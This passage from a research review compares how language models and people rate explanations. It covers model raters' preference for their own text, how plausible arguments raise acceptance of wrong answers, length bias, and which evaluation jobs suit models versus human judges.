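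DeepSeek-R1 wrote the highest-scoring explanations, with an average of 4.66 out of 5, followed by GPT-4o with 4.29 and a small Llama model with 3.90. The two raters were DeepSeek-R1, which scored its own explanations, and GPT-4, which is closely related to GPT-4o. The Llama model was related to neither rater, but it was also much the weakest of the three, so its last place may be accurate. DeepSeek-R1's lead over GPT-4o needs confirmation from people or unrelated models. Lukassen and colleagues averaged the two raters' scores, which reduces the effect of a rater's preference for its own text but does not remove it.

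Explanations based on real information about what had influenced the forecast scored 4.28, and those without it scored 4.24. People in the film-recommendation study by Wardatzky and colleagues also rated invented reasons highly. The study by Lukassen and colleagues shows which explanations two models score highly. Its results can help researchers choose what to test on householders, but they can't establish what householders find clear or useful. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure people's opinions or whether the explanations improved decisions.

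### Plausible explanations, length and a model's own text

Explanations can sway model raters much as they sway people. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 14 models judged answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation. The models rejected 42% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 30% with an ordinary, plausible one. They also rejected fewer right answers, 13% instead of 23%, so the change was hard to see in their overall accuracy, which fell by less than two percentage points. The explanations mostly made the models more likely to accept any answer, without making them clearly worse at telling right from wrong.

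Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in people, who agreed more with both right and wrong answers when they saw an explanation. The two experiments used different questions, so their effect sizes aren't comparable. Palta and colleagues gave people and 17 models the same commonsense questions. The table shows how an argument for an answer changed the answer's plausibility rating on a five-point scale.

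| | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, social questions | +0.47 | +0.88 | +0.82 |
| Wrong answers, general questions | +0.45 | +1.03 | +0.92 |
| Right answers, social questions | −0.26 | +0.26 | +0.42 |
| Right answers, general questions | −0.44 | +0.25 | +0.31 |

The argument raised the models' ratings of wrong answers about twice as much as it raised people's. It also raised the models' ratings of right answers, but lowered people's. So the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers on social questions shrank by 0.73 points for people, 0.62 for OpenAI's models and 0.40 for the other models. A model that accepted answers rated above a fixed threshold would accept many more wrong answers when they came with arguments, but its ranking of the answers would worsen no more than people's.

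The same table gives some evidence about models' preference for their own text. GPT-4o wrote the arguments, yet they swayed other companies' models almost as much as OpenAI's. In the study by Porbeck and colleagues, GPT-5 mini wrote all the explanations and was the strictest of the three raters. But Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was extremely lenient when Vaugrante and Hagendorff had it mark another Gemini model's answers, though it may be lenient towards all answers. The preference evidently varies, so it needs to be checked for. Because a model may score its own text highly when the text is good, researchers can have several models rate one another's explanations and compare the results with people's ratings.

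Model raters also seem to penalize excess length less than people do. Porbeck and colleagues' models rated 90% of explanations as brief enough, compared with 58% for people, and ACORN's models matched people least on unnecessary information. In the film study, however, longer explanations got higher scores from both models and people, with similar correlations. People didn't agree unanimously on the brevity of any of the 24 bug explanations, so a model can't match everyone.

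### Which jobs to give a model

Screening many candidates is the best-supported use, particularly for groundedness, where the model is given the source text. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, GPT-6 Astra accepted 247 explanations as grounded, and most people agreed on 238 of them. It also rejected 33 that people accepted, about 12% of the good ones. Losing these is acceptable when there are plenty of candidates, but a screen is useful only if it also rejects most of the bad ones.

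Some models screen more strictly than others. In *EJAI* (2026), GPT-4o flagged 7 of 185 claims as unsupported and GPT-6 Astra flagged 25, while people flagged about 9% of the claims they checked, which would be 17 or 18 out of 185. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's extra flags repeated the same objection about a claim's scope. A person could settle that objection once and rewrite the instructions.

Models can also compare many versions of an explanation during development, leaving people to test only the best ones. Porbeck and colleagues offer some evidence that models' scores are useful. When DeepSeek-V3.2 had three kinds of information about a bug, its repairs passed the test 89% of the time after its highest-scoring explanations and 34% after its lowest-scoring ones, compared with 50% with no explanation. However, easy bugs may have led to both better explanations and better repairs, and the same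 model wrote the explanations, scored them and made the repairs.

People are still needed to set a pass mark, show whether an explanation helps them, and say what a particular group values. Telling a model to answer as a manager doesn't show what managers think. GPT-5.4 gave lower scores when answering as an ordinary user, as one might expect. But Fleischhauer and colleagues averaged its scores across all four roles before comparing them with people's scores, so they didn't test whether any role matched the real group.

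Specialists may be especially hard to imitate. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared three older models with a legal expert on whether selected passages explained the outcome of human-rights cases. Agreement was at best fair, and 30 documents were too few to measure it reliably. The expert's judgements were stable, but the models' judgements of the same document often differed. Because the comparison included only one expert, it could not show what other lawyers want.
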